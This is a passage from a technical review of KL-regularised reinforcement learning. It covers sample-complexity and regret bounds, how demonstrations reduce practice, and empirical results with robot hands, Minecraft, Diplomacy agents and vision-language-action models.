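The preprint also qualifies the Bayesian interpretation of the penalty, in which reward acts as evidence. If transitions are random, conditioning fully on success changes the transition probabilities as well as the policy, as though the agent could count on good luck. The regularised objective changes only the policy. This difference can make the fully conditioned solution much harder to learn. In a small example with H/λ up to 20, estimates of that solution stayed far from the truth until N was of order exp(H/(2λ)), which is about 22,000 when H/λ = 20. The regularised policy's error was below 0.1 from N = 8 onwards.

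### One-step problems

More is known about contextual bandits, where each episode is a single choice. The learner sees a context (such as a prompt), chooses an action (such as a response), and observes a reward. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) note that earlier analyses with a KL penalty found a rate of 1/ε², no better than without the penalty. Those analyses bounded the shortfall by the error in the estimated reward. Zhao and colleagues bound it by the squared error divided by λ, and obtain a rate of 1/(λε) for small ε.

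The result depends on how well the reference policy covers the possible contexts and actions. For any two candidate reward functions, consider the ratio of their largest squared disagreement on any context and action to their average squared disagreement on data from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest such ratio over all pairs. If D² is large, two reward functions can agree closely on the reference policy's data and still differ widely elsewhere. For rewards linear in d features, a well-chosen reference policy can bring D² down to order d, but an unsuitable one can make it arbitrarily large.

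The algorithm first draws about D²/λ² samples from the reference policy and fits a reward function to them. By the definition of D², this is enough to bring the fitted reward within about λ of the true one everywhere. Errors of that size change the probabilities in the exponential formula by at most a constant factor, so the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward gives reasonable probability to everything the true optimal policy is likely to choose. The algorithm then draws about 1/(λε) more samples from this intermediate policy and refits the reward on all the data. The squared error, averaged over the true optimal policy's choices, is now about λε, and dividing by λ gives a shortfall of about ε.

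The total number of samples is therefore of order D²/λ² + 1/(λε), leaving out factors for the scale of the rewards and the size of the reward class. Poor coverage adds a fixed number of samples to this total, whereas in the earlier analyses it multiplied the 1/ε² term. For D² = 100 and λ = 0.1, the fixed term is 10,000 samples, which is the larger part of the total unless ε is below 0.001. The fast rate may therefore help little in practice when coverage is poor and a rough answer is enough.

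Zhao and colleagues also show that for λ below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least order min(1/(λε), 1/ε²) samples on some problem. As in Liu's result, the bound switches from one term to the other when λ is about equal to ε. The bound does not contain D², so it leaves open whether the first stage needs so many samples. The paper extends both results to rewards that the learner infers from comparisons.

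Regret, unlike sample complexity, adds up the learner's shortfall in every round. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies regret over T rounds in the simplest case, a bandit with K actions and no context. Its algorithm adds a bonus to each action's average reward and applies the exponential formula to the result, much as UCBVI-Ent+ does within an episode, but it has no separate exploratory step.

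| Penalty | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: λ ≥ √(K/T) | (K/λ) log² T | (K/λ) log T |
| Weak: λ ≤ √(K/T) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

The table leaves out constants and the other logarithms. Under a strong penalty, the loss per round falls roughly as 1/t, so the total loss grows as log T. Under a weak penalty, the loss per round falls as 1/√t and the total grows as √T, as in a bandit without a penalty. The boundary between weak and strong drops as the number of rounds grows. With ten actions, it is at λ = 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.003 after a million, so any fixed penalty eventually counts as strong.

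### Fast progress toward which goal?

All these fast rates are measured against the regularised optimum. That is the right comparison if the goal is the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference, but it can be misleading if the goal is as much reward as possible. Suppose again that two actions have values that differ by 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, with λ = 1. A learner that had found the regularised optimum exactly would have no further regularised regret, but it would still take the worse action 47.5% of the time. Over a million rounds, it would earn about 47,500 less reward than if it always took the better action. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not be optimal when judged by ordinary regret.

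The remedy is to make λ small enough that the regularised optimum is nearly optimal for the original problem too, but this gives up the gain. Suppose that the reference is uniform. A policy that always takes the best action has a divergence of ln A from the reference at each step, or H ln A over an episode. The penalty can therefore lower the value of the regularised optimum by at most λH ln A. To guarantee that this is no more than ε, we need

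λ ≤ ε/(H ln A).

With 20 steps, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, λ can be at most 0.0036, far below ε. This puts the problem in the slow regime, where Liu's rate is KH³/ε², the same as without a penalty. Substituting this λ into the bound for UCBVI-Ent+ gives H⁶S²A ln A/ε².

A better algorithm could not avoid this, because learning without a penalty requires KH³/ε² transitions in the worst case, even with a simulator, and a uniform reference contains no information about which actions are good. Ji and colleagues note that several earlier papers used KL penalties inside their algorithms but judged the results by unregularised reward, so the 1/ε² lower bound still applied.

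λ must be so small because the divergence, H ln A, is large. If the reference is a clone of a good expert, the divergence can be much smaller, and λ can be proportionally larger.

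## How many episodes of practice do demonstrations save?

A strong penalty shortens practice but pulls the learner toward the clone, which is harmless only if the clone resembles a good policy. More demonstrations bring the clone closer to the expert, so the penalty can be stronger without sacrificing too much reward. To derive a number of episodes, Tiapkin and colleagues bound how much the penalty can reduce reward, then choose the strongest penalty for which that reduction is acceptable.

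### What the penalty can cost

Write V for the value of a policy, V* for the best attainable value, and J for the regularised value with the clone as reference, so that J = V − λ × KL(policy ‖ clone), where KL is the trajectory KL throughout. Suppose that the expert's value is within e of V*, and that the learner stops practising once its J is within u of the highest possible J. Then

V* − V(learner) ≤ e + V(expert) − V(learner)

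= e + J(expert) − J(learner) + λ KL(expert ‖ clone) − λ KL(learner ‖ clone)

≤ e + u + λ KL(expert ‖ clone) − λ KL(learner ‖ clone)

≤ e + u + λ KL(expert ‖ clone).

The first line uses the assumption about the expert. The second replaces each V with J plus the corresponding penalty. The third holds because J(expert) cannot exceed the maximum J, and J(learner) is within u of that maximum. The last line drops the learner's penalty because that term can only lower the total.

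More practice reduces u, and more demonstrations reduce KL(expert ‖ clone), but neither affects e. The third line also implies that the learner gets more reward than the expert if its divergence from the clone exceeds the expert's by more than u/λ. A well-practised learner therefore moves far from the clone only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty for diverging.

### How strong a penalty N demonstrations allow

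To return a policy within ε of the best, Tiapkin and colleagues allow ε/2 for the expert's shortfall, ε/4 for unfinished practice and ε/4 for the penalty. The last of these requires λ × KL(expert ‖ clone) to be at most ε/4. Since practice takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(λε), the best choice is the largest λ that satisfies this. The cloning error is of order SAH/N, which gives

λ of order Nε/(SAH).

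The printed theorem gives this value for δ, the failure probability, but the derivation and a later corollary show that it is the value of λ. The learner cannot measure its clone's divergence from an unknown expert, so in the theory it sets λ from the upper bound on that divergence, and this bound depends only on known quantities.

Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on the clone's error, doubles the permitted λ, and halves the number of episodes. Substituting this λ into the rate for UCBVI-Ent+, H⁵S²A/(λε), gives a total of

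H⁵S²A/ε × SAH/(Nε) = H⁶S³A²/(Nε²)

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. In linear decision processes with d features, the cloning error is of order dH/N when there are not too many actions, so λ is of order Nε/(dH). The practice rate of H⁵d²/(λε) then becomes H⁶d³/(Nε²), which does not depend on the number of states.

The linear result requires an expert that is both a softmax policy and within ε/2 of the best. Such an expert always exists, because a result of Tiapkin and colleagues implies that both conditions hold for the optimal policy under a penalty of strength ε/(2H ln A) that pulls it toward uniformly random play.

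LSVI-UCB-Ent, the algorithm for linear processes, runs for a number of episodes fixed in advance and returns one of the policies it computed, chosen at random. It does not use the stopping rule of UCBVI-Ent+ because the inequality behind that rule has no known counterpart for linear processes.

### A worked example

The figures in this example come from the formulas with all constants and logarithms left out. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.01, the best algorithms without demonstrations need about SAH³/ε² episodes, or 800 million. With 16 million demonstrations, the formula for λ gives 200 and the total comes to 80 million episodes, apparently a tenfold saving.

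The proof doesn't cover this calculation, because the bound for UCBVI-Ent+ requires λ ≤ H, and H is 10 here. At λ = 10 the bound is 1.6 billion episodes, twice the bound without demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, its clone loses only about SAH²/N, so 800,000 demonstrations would bring the clone within 0.01 of the expert without any practice. At this tolerance, the theory shows no benefit from combining demonstrations with practice.

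The combination does better at ε = 0.001, where learning without demonstrations takes 80 billion episodes. The last two columns of the table show the cloning bounds for the same number of demonstrations, SAH²/N for a deterministic expert and √(SAH³/N) for a stochastic one.

| Demonstrations | λ | Episodes of practice | Clone's loss, deterministic expert | Clone's loss, random expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
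| 400,000 | 0.5 | 320 billion | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 1.6 million | 2 | 80 billion | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 4 million | 5 | 32 billion | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 8 million | 10 | 16 billion | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Judging by the bounds, a learner with 400,000 demonstrations would do better to ignore them. With 1.6 million, the two methods do equally well. With 4 million, each demonstration saves about 12,000 episodes of practice. At 8 million, λ reaches its limit, and a policy cloned from a deterministic expert is already within the tolerance.

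### The range in which the bound helps

The break-even point follows from comparing the two rates. Practice with a penalty takes H⁵S²A/(λε) episodes and learning without one takes H³SA/ε², so the penalty helps only if λ is more than H²S times ε. In the example, that factor is 2,000. Substituting λ = Nε/(SAH) gives

N > H³S²A,

which is 1.6 million demonstrations at any tolerance. At the other end, λ ≤ H means that N can be at most SAH²/ε. This is also the number of demonstrations at which a deterministic expert's clone needs no practice. The two limits leave a gap between them only if ε < 1/(HS), which is 0.005 in the example. The largest saving occurs at the upper limit and is a factor of 1/(HSε), which is 5 for ε = 0.001.

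Practice can help more when the expert is random. With 8 million demonstrations, the cloning bound for a random expert is still 0.10, a hundred times the tolerance, and cloning alone would need 80 billion demonstrations to bring the bound down to the tolerance. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic expert would make practice unnecessary with this many demonstrations, but argue that in practical situations we can't assume that an expert is deterministic or optimal.

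But the table probably overstates this advantage, because a clone falls furthest short of its expert when the expert randomises between actions of very different value, and an expert that did this often would not be within ε/2 of the best policy. Also, if the guarantee only needs to hold on average, the SH²/N rate from Rajaraman and colleagues implies that plain cloning comes within 0.001 of the expert after about 2 million demonstrations, even if the expert randomises.

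### What if the expert is mediocre?

The inequality includes the expert's full shortfall e, so the theorem guarantees only that the learner will be nearly as good as the expert. If the best policy earns 10 and the expert earns 6, the theorem guarantees the learner just under 6. The learner may still surpass the expert, because it practises on the true reward, but the theorem does not quantify the improvement.

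The same argument works with any other policy in the expert's place:

V(policy) − V(learner) ≤ u + λ KL(policy ‖ clone).

A learner can therefore come close to a policy better than the expert if the penalty term, λ times that policy's divergence from the clone, is small. Suppose the expert takes the best action half the time at each of 10 steps, and the clone copies the expert accurately. The divergence from the best policy to the clone is then 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. With λ = 5, the penalty term is about 35, which is more than the largest possible total reward, so the inequality gives no useful guarantee. Reducing the term to 0.001 would require a λ of about 0.00014, which is far too small for the fast rate.

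The bound favours demonstrations only when the goal is to match an expert that is already very close to optimal. In the example, it helps only for tolerances below 0.005, so the expert must be within 0.0025 of the best total reward, out of a possible 10. If the expert instead fell short by 0.1, demonstrations and practice could guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.101. A learner without demonstrations would reach the same level in about 8 million episodes, compared with the 32 billion in the table.

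### How much of the threshold is real?

Much of the threshold of H³S²A demonstrations comes from how the number of practice episodes is analysed, not from a limit on what demonstrations can do. The calculation compares a loose upper bound, H⁵S²A/(λε), with the well-studied and nearly optimal rate for learning without demonstrations. The upper bound has an extra factor of H²S, which the demonstrations must offset before the calculation shows any benefit.

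The threshold depends heavily on the practice rate. An earlier algorithm, RL-Explore-Ent, had a rate of H⁸S⁴A/(λε). The last row of the table below uses a hypothetical rate of H³SA/(λε), which would match the known rate for unpenalised learning at λ = ε. Liu proved a rate of this kind for learners with a simulator, but the analogous rate for learners that must explore is still a conjecture.

| Practice rate | Demonstrations needed to break even | In the example |
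|---|---|---|
| H⁸S⁴A/(λε), RL-Explore-Ent | H⁶S⁴A | 640 billion |
| H⁵S²A/(λε), UCBVI-Ent+ | H³S²A | 1.6 million |
| H³SA/(λε), hypothetical | HSA | 800 |

Under the hypothetical rate, demonstrations would be useful even at ε = 0.01. With 100,000 of them, λ would be 1.25 and practice would take 6.4 million episodes instead of 800 million. Cloning a deterministic expert without any practice would still take eight times as many demonstrations to reach the tolerance.

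The constants in the proven bound, however, are large. With 4 million demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound on the clone's divergence is about 0.91, whereas SAH/N is only 0.0002. A learner that set λ from this bound would have to use about 0.00027 instead of 5, which is below ε, where a penalty brings no gain. Justifying λ = 5 from the bound would take about 175 billion demonstrations. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the true divergence may be far below the bound.

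Despite these reservations, the trade-off between demonstrations, practice episodes and tolerance still holds. Within the range where the analysis applies, doubling the demonstrations halves the bound on practice episodes. For a fixed number of demonstrations, halving the tolerance requires four times as many episodes, just as it does without demonstrations. If the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to 1/ε, the practice bound grows only as 1/ε.

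It is less clear that the amount of practice needed falls as 1/N. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives a lower bound on the cloning error, but not on the number of practice episodes needed. The formula is also loose in at least one case: with 8 million demonstrations of a deterministic expert, the example requires no practice, but the formula still gives 16 billion episodes.

### A reference policy that only narrows the choice

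A lower bound exists for a related problem. *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can freely look up the action probabilities of a reference policy. It measures the quality of this policy by a coverage coefficient, C*. For each state and action, divide how often an optimal policy visits that state and takes that action by how often the reference policy does. C* is the largest of these ratios. If the reference policy does everything the optimal policy does at least half as often, C* is at most 2.

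One simple method is to play only the reference policy and then work out a better policy from the recorded episodes. This requires pessimism: the learner lowers the estimated value of actions with few observations so that it does not select them by mistake. Xie and colleagues prove that their version needs about H³SC*/ε² episodes when ε is small. Exploring without the reference takes H³SA/ε², so the reference is useful if C* is smaller than the number of actions, A.

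We might expect a cleverer algorithm to explore and use the reference at the same time, and so beat both methods. For C* of at least 2, Xie and colleagues prove that none can do so in the worst case, because every algorithm needs at least order

H³S min(C*, A)/ε²

episodes on some problem. Their hard case consists of about HS separate choices, each with one slightly better action. The reference picks uniformly among the first few actions, and the best one is always in that group. The reference therefore rules out the remaining actions but provides no information about which action in the group is best, so the learner still has to try them all.

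This is consistent with the 1/N bound, which assumes a much better reference. The reference in the hard case cannot be within ε of optimal, since the learner could otherwise return it without playing any episodes. If the group contains four actions, the trajectory KL from the best policy to the reference can be as large as H ln 4, or 13.9 for 10 steps. With ε = 0.01, the penalty weight would have to be below 0.00072, and the fast rate would bring no gain.

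A good clone can also score well on one measure of quality and badly on the other. Suppose a deterministic, optimal expert reaches some state in one episode out of a thousand, and no demonstration includes it. With four actions to guess from, the clone takes the right one there a quarter of the time, so if it reaches the state about as often as the expert does, C* is at least about 4. By this measure the clone is no better than having no reference, yet the state adds only 0.001 × ln 4, or 0.0014, to the trajectory KL. C* depends on the worst ratio however rare the state is, whereas the KL divergence weights each state by how often the expert visits it. Xie and colleagues mention that earlier work obtained a faster rate when C* is within about 1/N of 1, which is closer to the case of an accurate clone.

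Combining the two methods does help if the reference is good for only part of the episode. Suppose that it covers an optimal policy up to step h, with coefficient C, and may be useless afterwards. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues first plays the reference up to step h and explores from there, which shows it how to act in the remaining steps. It then collects more episodes with the reference to improve the first h steps. For small ε, the total is of order

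[ H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC² ] / ε².

With 10 steps, 20 actions, h = 8 and C = 2, this is 2,240 × S/ε², compared with 20,000 × S/ε² for exploring from scratch. Following the reference for eight steps and acting randomly for the last two could raise the coverage coefficient to about 20², or 400. The purely offline method would then need far more episodes than either.

### Learning from the recorded transitions

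Demonstration-regularised learning uses the demonstrations only to clone a policy. The demonstrations also record which state followed each action, but UCBVI-Ent+ estimates the transition probabilities from its own episodes alone. Hybrid reinforcement learning, which combines an existing dataset with new interaction, uses the recorded transitions directly.

*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) allows the dataset to miss a fraction σ of the optimal policy's visits, averaged over the steps, and applies the coverage coefficient only to the rest. A larger σ can make this coefficient smaller, because the analysis can then exclude the worst-covered states and actions.

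Their algorithm first estimates which states and actions the dataset covers, and which ones different policies would reach. It then collects new episodes with two policies, one that imitates the dataset and one that explores the states and actions the dataset covers poorly. Finally, it applies a pessimistic offline method to the combined old and new data. It needs rewards only in this last stage.

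Li and colleagues show that the number of exploratory episodes may only need to be proportional to σ, where σ = 1 means learning with no dataset. If the data miss 5% of what the optimal policy visits, exploration could shrink to about a twentieth. This does not conflict with the lower bound of Xie and colleagues, which applies to references that cover everything the optimal policy does.

These methods also need data that includes the actions an optimal policy would take, but the demonstrator need not take them reliably. A mediocre expert that sometimes acts well can be enough for a guarantee relative to the best policy, whereas the penalty method's guarantee includes the expert's whole shortfall from that policy. However, the data may not show which actions are right, so the learner has to work that out from the rewards.

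For linear decision processes, *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) describes a result by Wagenmaker and Pacchiano in which offline data reduce the leading term from 1/ε² to 1/ε^(8/5). At ε = 0.001, this makes the term about 16 times smaller, ignoring constants. The result assumes that the dataset has good coverage and the learner collects a limited number of new episodes. According to Li and colleagues, the dataset has to cover all policies, not just an optimal one, and the analysis shows no gain for finite states with no further structure.

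Existing data can also reduce computation. *Hybrid RL* (2022) presents Hy-Q, a simple algorithm that learns from offline and online data together, and shows that combining the two avoids computational obstacles that arise with either alone.

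## Does staying near demonstrations speed up and steady training in games and robotics?

In the worked example above, the bounds showed no saving with fewer than 1.6 million demonstrations, but roboticists have reported large savings from 25 demonstrations. Their policies are neural networks, which can carry over what they learn in one state to similar ones, and their tasks are far from the worst case. Many also use an added imitation loss instead of a KL penalty, which pushes the learner toward the expert's recorded actions, but only in the states the expert visited.

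Either kind of pull toward the demonstrations can lead the learner to rewards it would not find by chance. It can also preserve skills that further training would erase. But if the demonstrations are poor, it can hold the learner back.

### Finding the reward

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and reposition a pen. They used 25 demonstrations per task. People recorded these in virtual reality, except for the pen task, where a policy trained by reinforcement learning produced them.

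Demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG) starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations, then trains it with a policy gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Each update also includes an imitation loss rather than a KL penalty. The coefficient of this loss shrinks by 5% per iteration, reaching 8% of its initial value after 50 iterations. The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach a 90% success rate.

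| Task | DAPG, reward only for success | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, reward only for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Door | 4.7 | 16 | Never |
| Pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

A shaped reward is designed by hand to guide the learner toward a solution. Compared with learning from a shaped reward without demonstrations, using demonstrations reduced training time by a factor of between 3.5 (door) and 29 (pen). Rajeswaran and colleagues report a nearly thirtyfold saving on the ball task, but their own hours give a factor of 17, which still amounts to about 6,600 episodes saved per demonstration. When only success was rewarded, random exploration never succeeded at three of the tasks, so the learner had nothing to learn from.

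The clones usually failed on their own. In the hammer task, for example, the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. A poor clone can evidently still be a good starting point for exploration. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from this starting point and how much from the added loss. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) reports high success rates both for DAPG and for another method that fine-tunes a clone with reinforcement learning, so the exact form of the loss may matter less than the starting point.

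Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) tested the added imitation loss separately in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. Their simulated robot arm had to push, slide, lift or stack objects, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The learner consists of a policy and a critic, a network that estimates action values. The imitation loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The method also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at moving the object to wherever it ended up. Without this replay, the learner never stacked three blocks.

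The full method learned pushing four times as fast and sliding twice as fast as the same learner without demonstrations. It also learned to pick up a block and place it in the air, which the learner without demonstrations never managed, because random movements hardly ever grasp a block.

In the ablation, Nair and colleagues removed the imitation loss but let the learner keep training on the recorded demonstrations. Learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long, and the learner never succeeded with taller stacks. In the four-block task, which rewarded each correctly placed block, it placed one more block and then stopped. Continuing could have earned more reward but risked knocking over the blocks already in place. The imitation loss got the policy past this point. The evidence for taller stacks rests on only two training runs for four and five blocks and one for six.

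*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) studied exploration directly by comparing R2D3, an agent that learns from human demonstrations without a KL penalty, with R2D2, the same agent without demonstrations. In one task, the agent had to push a block onto a sensor to reach an apple. After five billion steps, R2D3 was still far from solving the task regularly, but it took many more relevant actions than R2D2.

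### Keeping skills that have not yet paid off

Reinforcement learning can quickly undo what a policy learned by cloning demonstrations. When Nair and colleagues cloned a policy and then continued with reinforcement learning alone, it stacked two blocks 65% of the time and three blocks 1% of the time, no better than the clone. Their full method succeeded 99% of the time on both tasks. In their account, the policy had learned from demonstrations but the critic had not, so the first updates followed meaningless value estimates and destroyed the policy.

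Forgetting can also happen later, if a skill becomes useful only after the learner has mastered several others. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) studied such a case in Minecraft, where the learner had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. This takes a long sequence of steps, from chopping wood to smelting iron and mining diamonds, and the learner received a reward for each item along the way. It started from a network that had cloned about 70,000 hours of human play from online videos, using actions that another network had inferred. Reinforcement learning then ran for about 1.3 million episodes with a KL penalty toward the frozen clone.

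A network with random initial weights earned almost no reward. The cloned network reached a reward of about 13, and one that had also cloned videos of the early game reached 25. The latter made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

Without the KL penalty, the same network stalled after 100,000 episodes. It obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the first items in the sequence. *Video PreTraining* suggests that while the network was learning to chop wood, it lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn any reward.

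The penalty may have helped not only by reducing forgetting but also by preventing large, destructive updates early in training. Without it, the network needed a learning rate about seven times lower, and at the standard rate it did not even learn to collect logs. The lower rate was the best of five the team tried, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but each result comes from a single run.

A penalty can preserve only what the clone can already do. The network that had not cloned early-game videos learned to make furnaces but never to smelt iron, despite the penalty. *Video PreTraining* attributes this to the clone being very unlikely to smelt at the start, even when it had the materials.

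### Playing well with people

AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II in 2019, also used a KL penalty toward a policy trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that such penalties had typically served to reduce the amount of training and aid exploration. They also wanted the penalty to make their agent compatible with human players.

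Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and choose their moves simultaneously. Winning almost always requires cooperation, and in the "no-press" version players can communicate only through their moves. An agent that practises only against copies of itself may settle on conventions that work with those copies but that no human follows, so it may play badly with people.

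Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, plans each turn as though each of the seven players maximised expected score minus λ times KL(player ‖ human clone), the same penalty as in the theory. To allow for different kinds of player, it draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. By the exponential formula, an extra 0.001 of expected score multiplies a move's odds by only 1.01 at λ = 0.1, but by about 22,000 at λ = 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore models some players as acting much like the clone, but uses the clone in its own play mainly to choose between nearly equal moves.

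The scores below are each agent's average share of the points. Seven equally strong players would average 14%.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Against other agents | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Learns to play against the clone | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Cloned start, no penalty | 15% | Not entered |
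| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Starting from a cloned policy alone raised the score against other agents by only two percentage points, compared with about 15 for Diplodocus. The agents also searched for moves differently, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain. When Bakhtin and colleagues gave all agents the same search method at test time, DORA and DNVI still scored far worse than Diplodocus-High. Their policies also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, whereas Diplodocus-High improved its score and continued to predict human moves accurately.

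In the tournament with 62 human participants, Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among those who played at least five games. Each agent played 50 games, so the standard error was about four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this is too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or to separate it clearly from BRBot.

The theory assumes that the environment responds the same way whatever the learner's style, so the penalty is the only drawback of departing from the cloned policy. But in Diplomacy the other players are part of the environment, so an unfamiliar style can itself lose points.

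### A clone that is most certain where it knows least

The smoothed clone for finitely many states acts at random where it has no data, so the penalty there is mild. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that neural-network clones can instead be nearly deterministic there, which makes the penalty large. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a clone often outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean and variance depend on the state. Maximum likelihood fits both to the demonstrations but does not control the variance elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variance fell to nearly zero away from the demonstrations.

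This makes the KL penalty explode. If the learner's action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the clone's has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, then

KL(learner ‖ clone) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [ σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the learner's mean, μ, differs from the clone's mean, μ₀, by 0.2. The last column of the table is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², the rate at which the divergence grows as μ moves further from μ₀.

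| Clone's standard deviation σ₀ | KL divergence | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 26 | 222 |
| 0.01 | 247 | 2,000 |

If the clone's standard deviation is 30 times smaller, the penalty's gradient is 900 times larger, even though the learner's mean hasn't moved. Once the penalty dominates the reward, the learner has to copy the clone's mean action, which may be little better than a guess far from the demonstrations.

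To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, unstable training and lower returns. Below a variance of 0.001, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

Their remedy is to clone the expert with a Gaussian process, which predicts the action in a new state from the demonstrated actions in similar states. The variance of its predictions starts at a preset level and falls only near the demonstrations, so the learner stays close to the expert there and is freer to explore elsewhere.

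With 25 demonstrations, this learner opened the door in 90% of attempts after 100,000 interactions with the simulator. AWAC, the previous leading method, which constrains the learner without fitting a separate clone, needed four times as many interactions. On three simulated walking and running tasks with 15 demonstrations each, the new method outperformed all the alternatives. On one of these, HalfCheetah, a single demonstration worked as well as 15.

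A further test on the door task shows that the variance was responsible. Rudner and colleagues gave several references the same mean actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained learner succeeded almost every time. With variances from neural networks, including combinations of several networks, it succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse.

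Setting a lower limit on the variance is not enough. The neural networks in this test already had a minimum of about 0.01, which prevents the most extreme penalties, but the pull toward the clone remains strong in states where the clone's mean is wrong. The Gaussian process slows training, and the slowdown grows with the number of recorded steps. With 15,000 steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. Rudner and colleagues tested it on compact descriptions of the robot's state and left camera images to future work.

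Whether the divergence explodes also depends on the order of the two distributions. *Video PreTraining* writes its penalty with the frozen clone first. For the last row of the table, KL(clone ‖ learner) is only 3.8, compared with 247 in the other order. Dividing the actions into a finite set also helps keep the divergence small. If the clone gives an action a probability of one in ten thousand, a learner that always takes that action has a divergence of only 9.2 from the clone.

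### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually train them on demonstrations first and have recently begun to improve them with reinforcement learning. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) compared several ways of using demonstrations in this second stage. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open model that represents actions as tokens from a finite set, on simulated robot tasks.

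Their basic method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. The reference was a clone trained on 2,000 demonstrations. They tried a KL penalty, again with the clone as the first argument, and an added imitation loss. The weight on each term stayed constant for 100,000 steps, then fell to zero over the next 200,000. One PPO run started from the clone, and the rest started from a version of OpenVLA already trained on a small set of demonstrations. The table shows success rates under the training conditions and under new ones that changed the scene, the instruction or the required movements.

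| Method | Practice steps | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, starting at the clone | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with imitation loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

The KL penalty roughly halved the practice needed. The 2,000 demonstrations saved 12,500 episodes of 80 steps each, or about six episodes per demonstration. This is far less than in the ball task, partly because plain PPO also benefited from earlier demonstrations here. The penalty was inactive for the last 700,000 steps, so its benefit must have come from earlier in training. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that it guided the learner while rewards were still rare.

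Starting from the cloned policy without a penalty helped less, particularly when the task required new movements. In that case, the success rate was 51%, compared with 79% for the KL penalty. Poyarkov and colleagues suspect that the network had fitted the demonstrations so closely that reinforcement learning could not easily change its behaviour.

Their test of penalty strength is harder to interpret. With initial strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, success in the training conditions was 68%, 82% and 93%. They conclude that stronger guidance works better, but plain PPO reached 75%, so the weakest penalty did worse than none. Most of the results come from two training runs and some from only one, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

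Other recent work keeps the penalty. *MAGNIFIED* (2026), which fine-tunes multimodal language models for motion planning, found that removing it made the plans worse and less like the demonstrations. *VLN-R1* (2025), on navigation from written instructions, uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to what it was before reinforcement learning, which is meant to discourage exploitation of the reward and unnatural responses.

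Limiting the size of each update, as PPO does, is a different kind of constraint. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) describes this limit as a bound on the distance from the current policy. Because the current policy keeps moving, many small updates can add up to a large departure from the clone. For example, suppose a Gaussian policy with standard deviation 0.1 shifts its mean by 0.02 at each update. Each shift produces a divergence of 0.02, but 50 shifts in the same direction produce a divergence of 50 from the starting policy.

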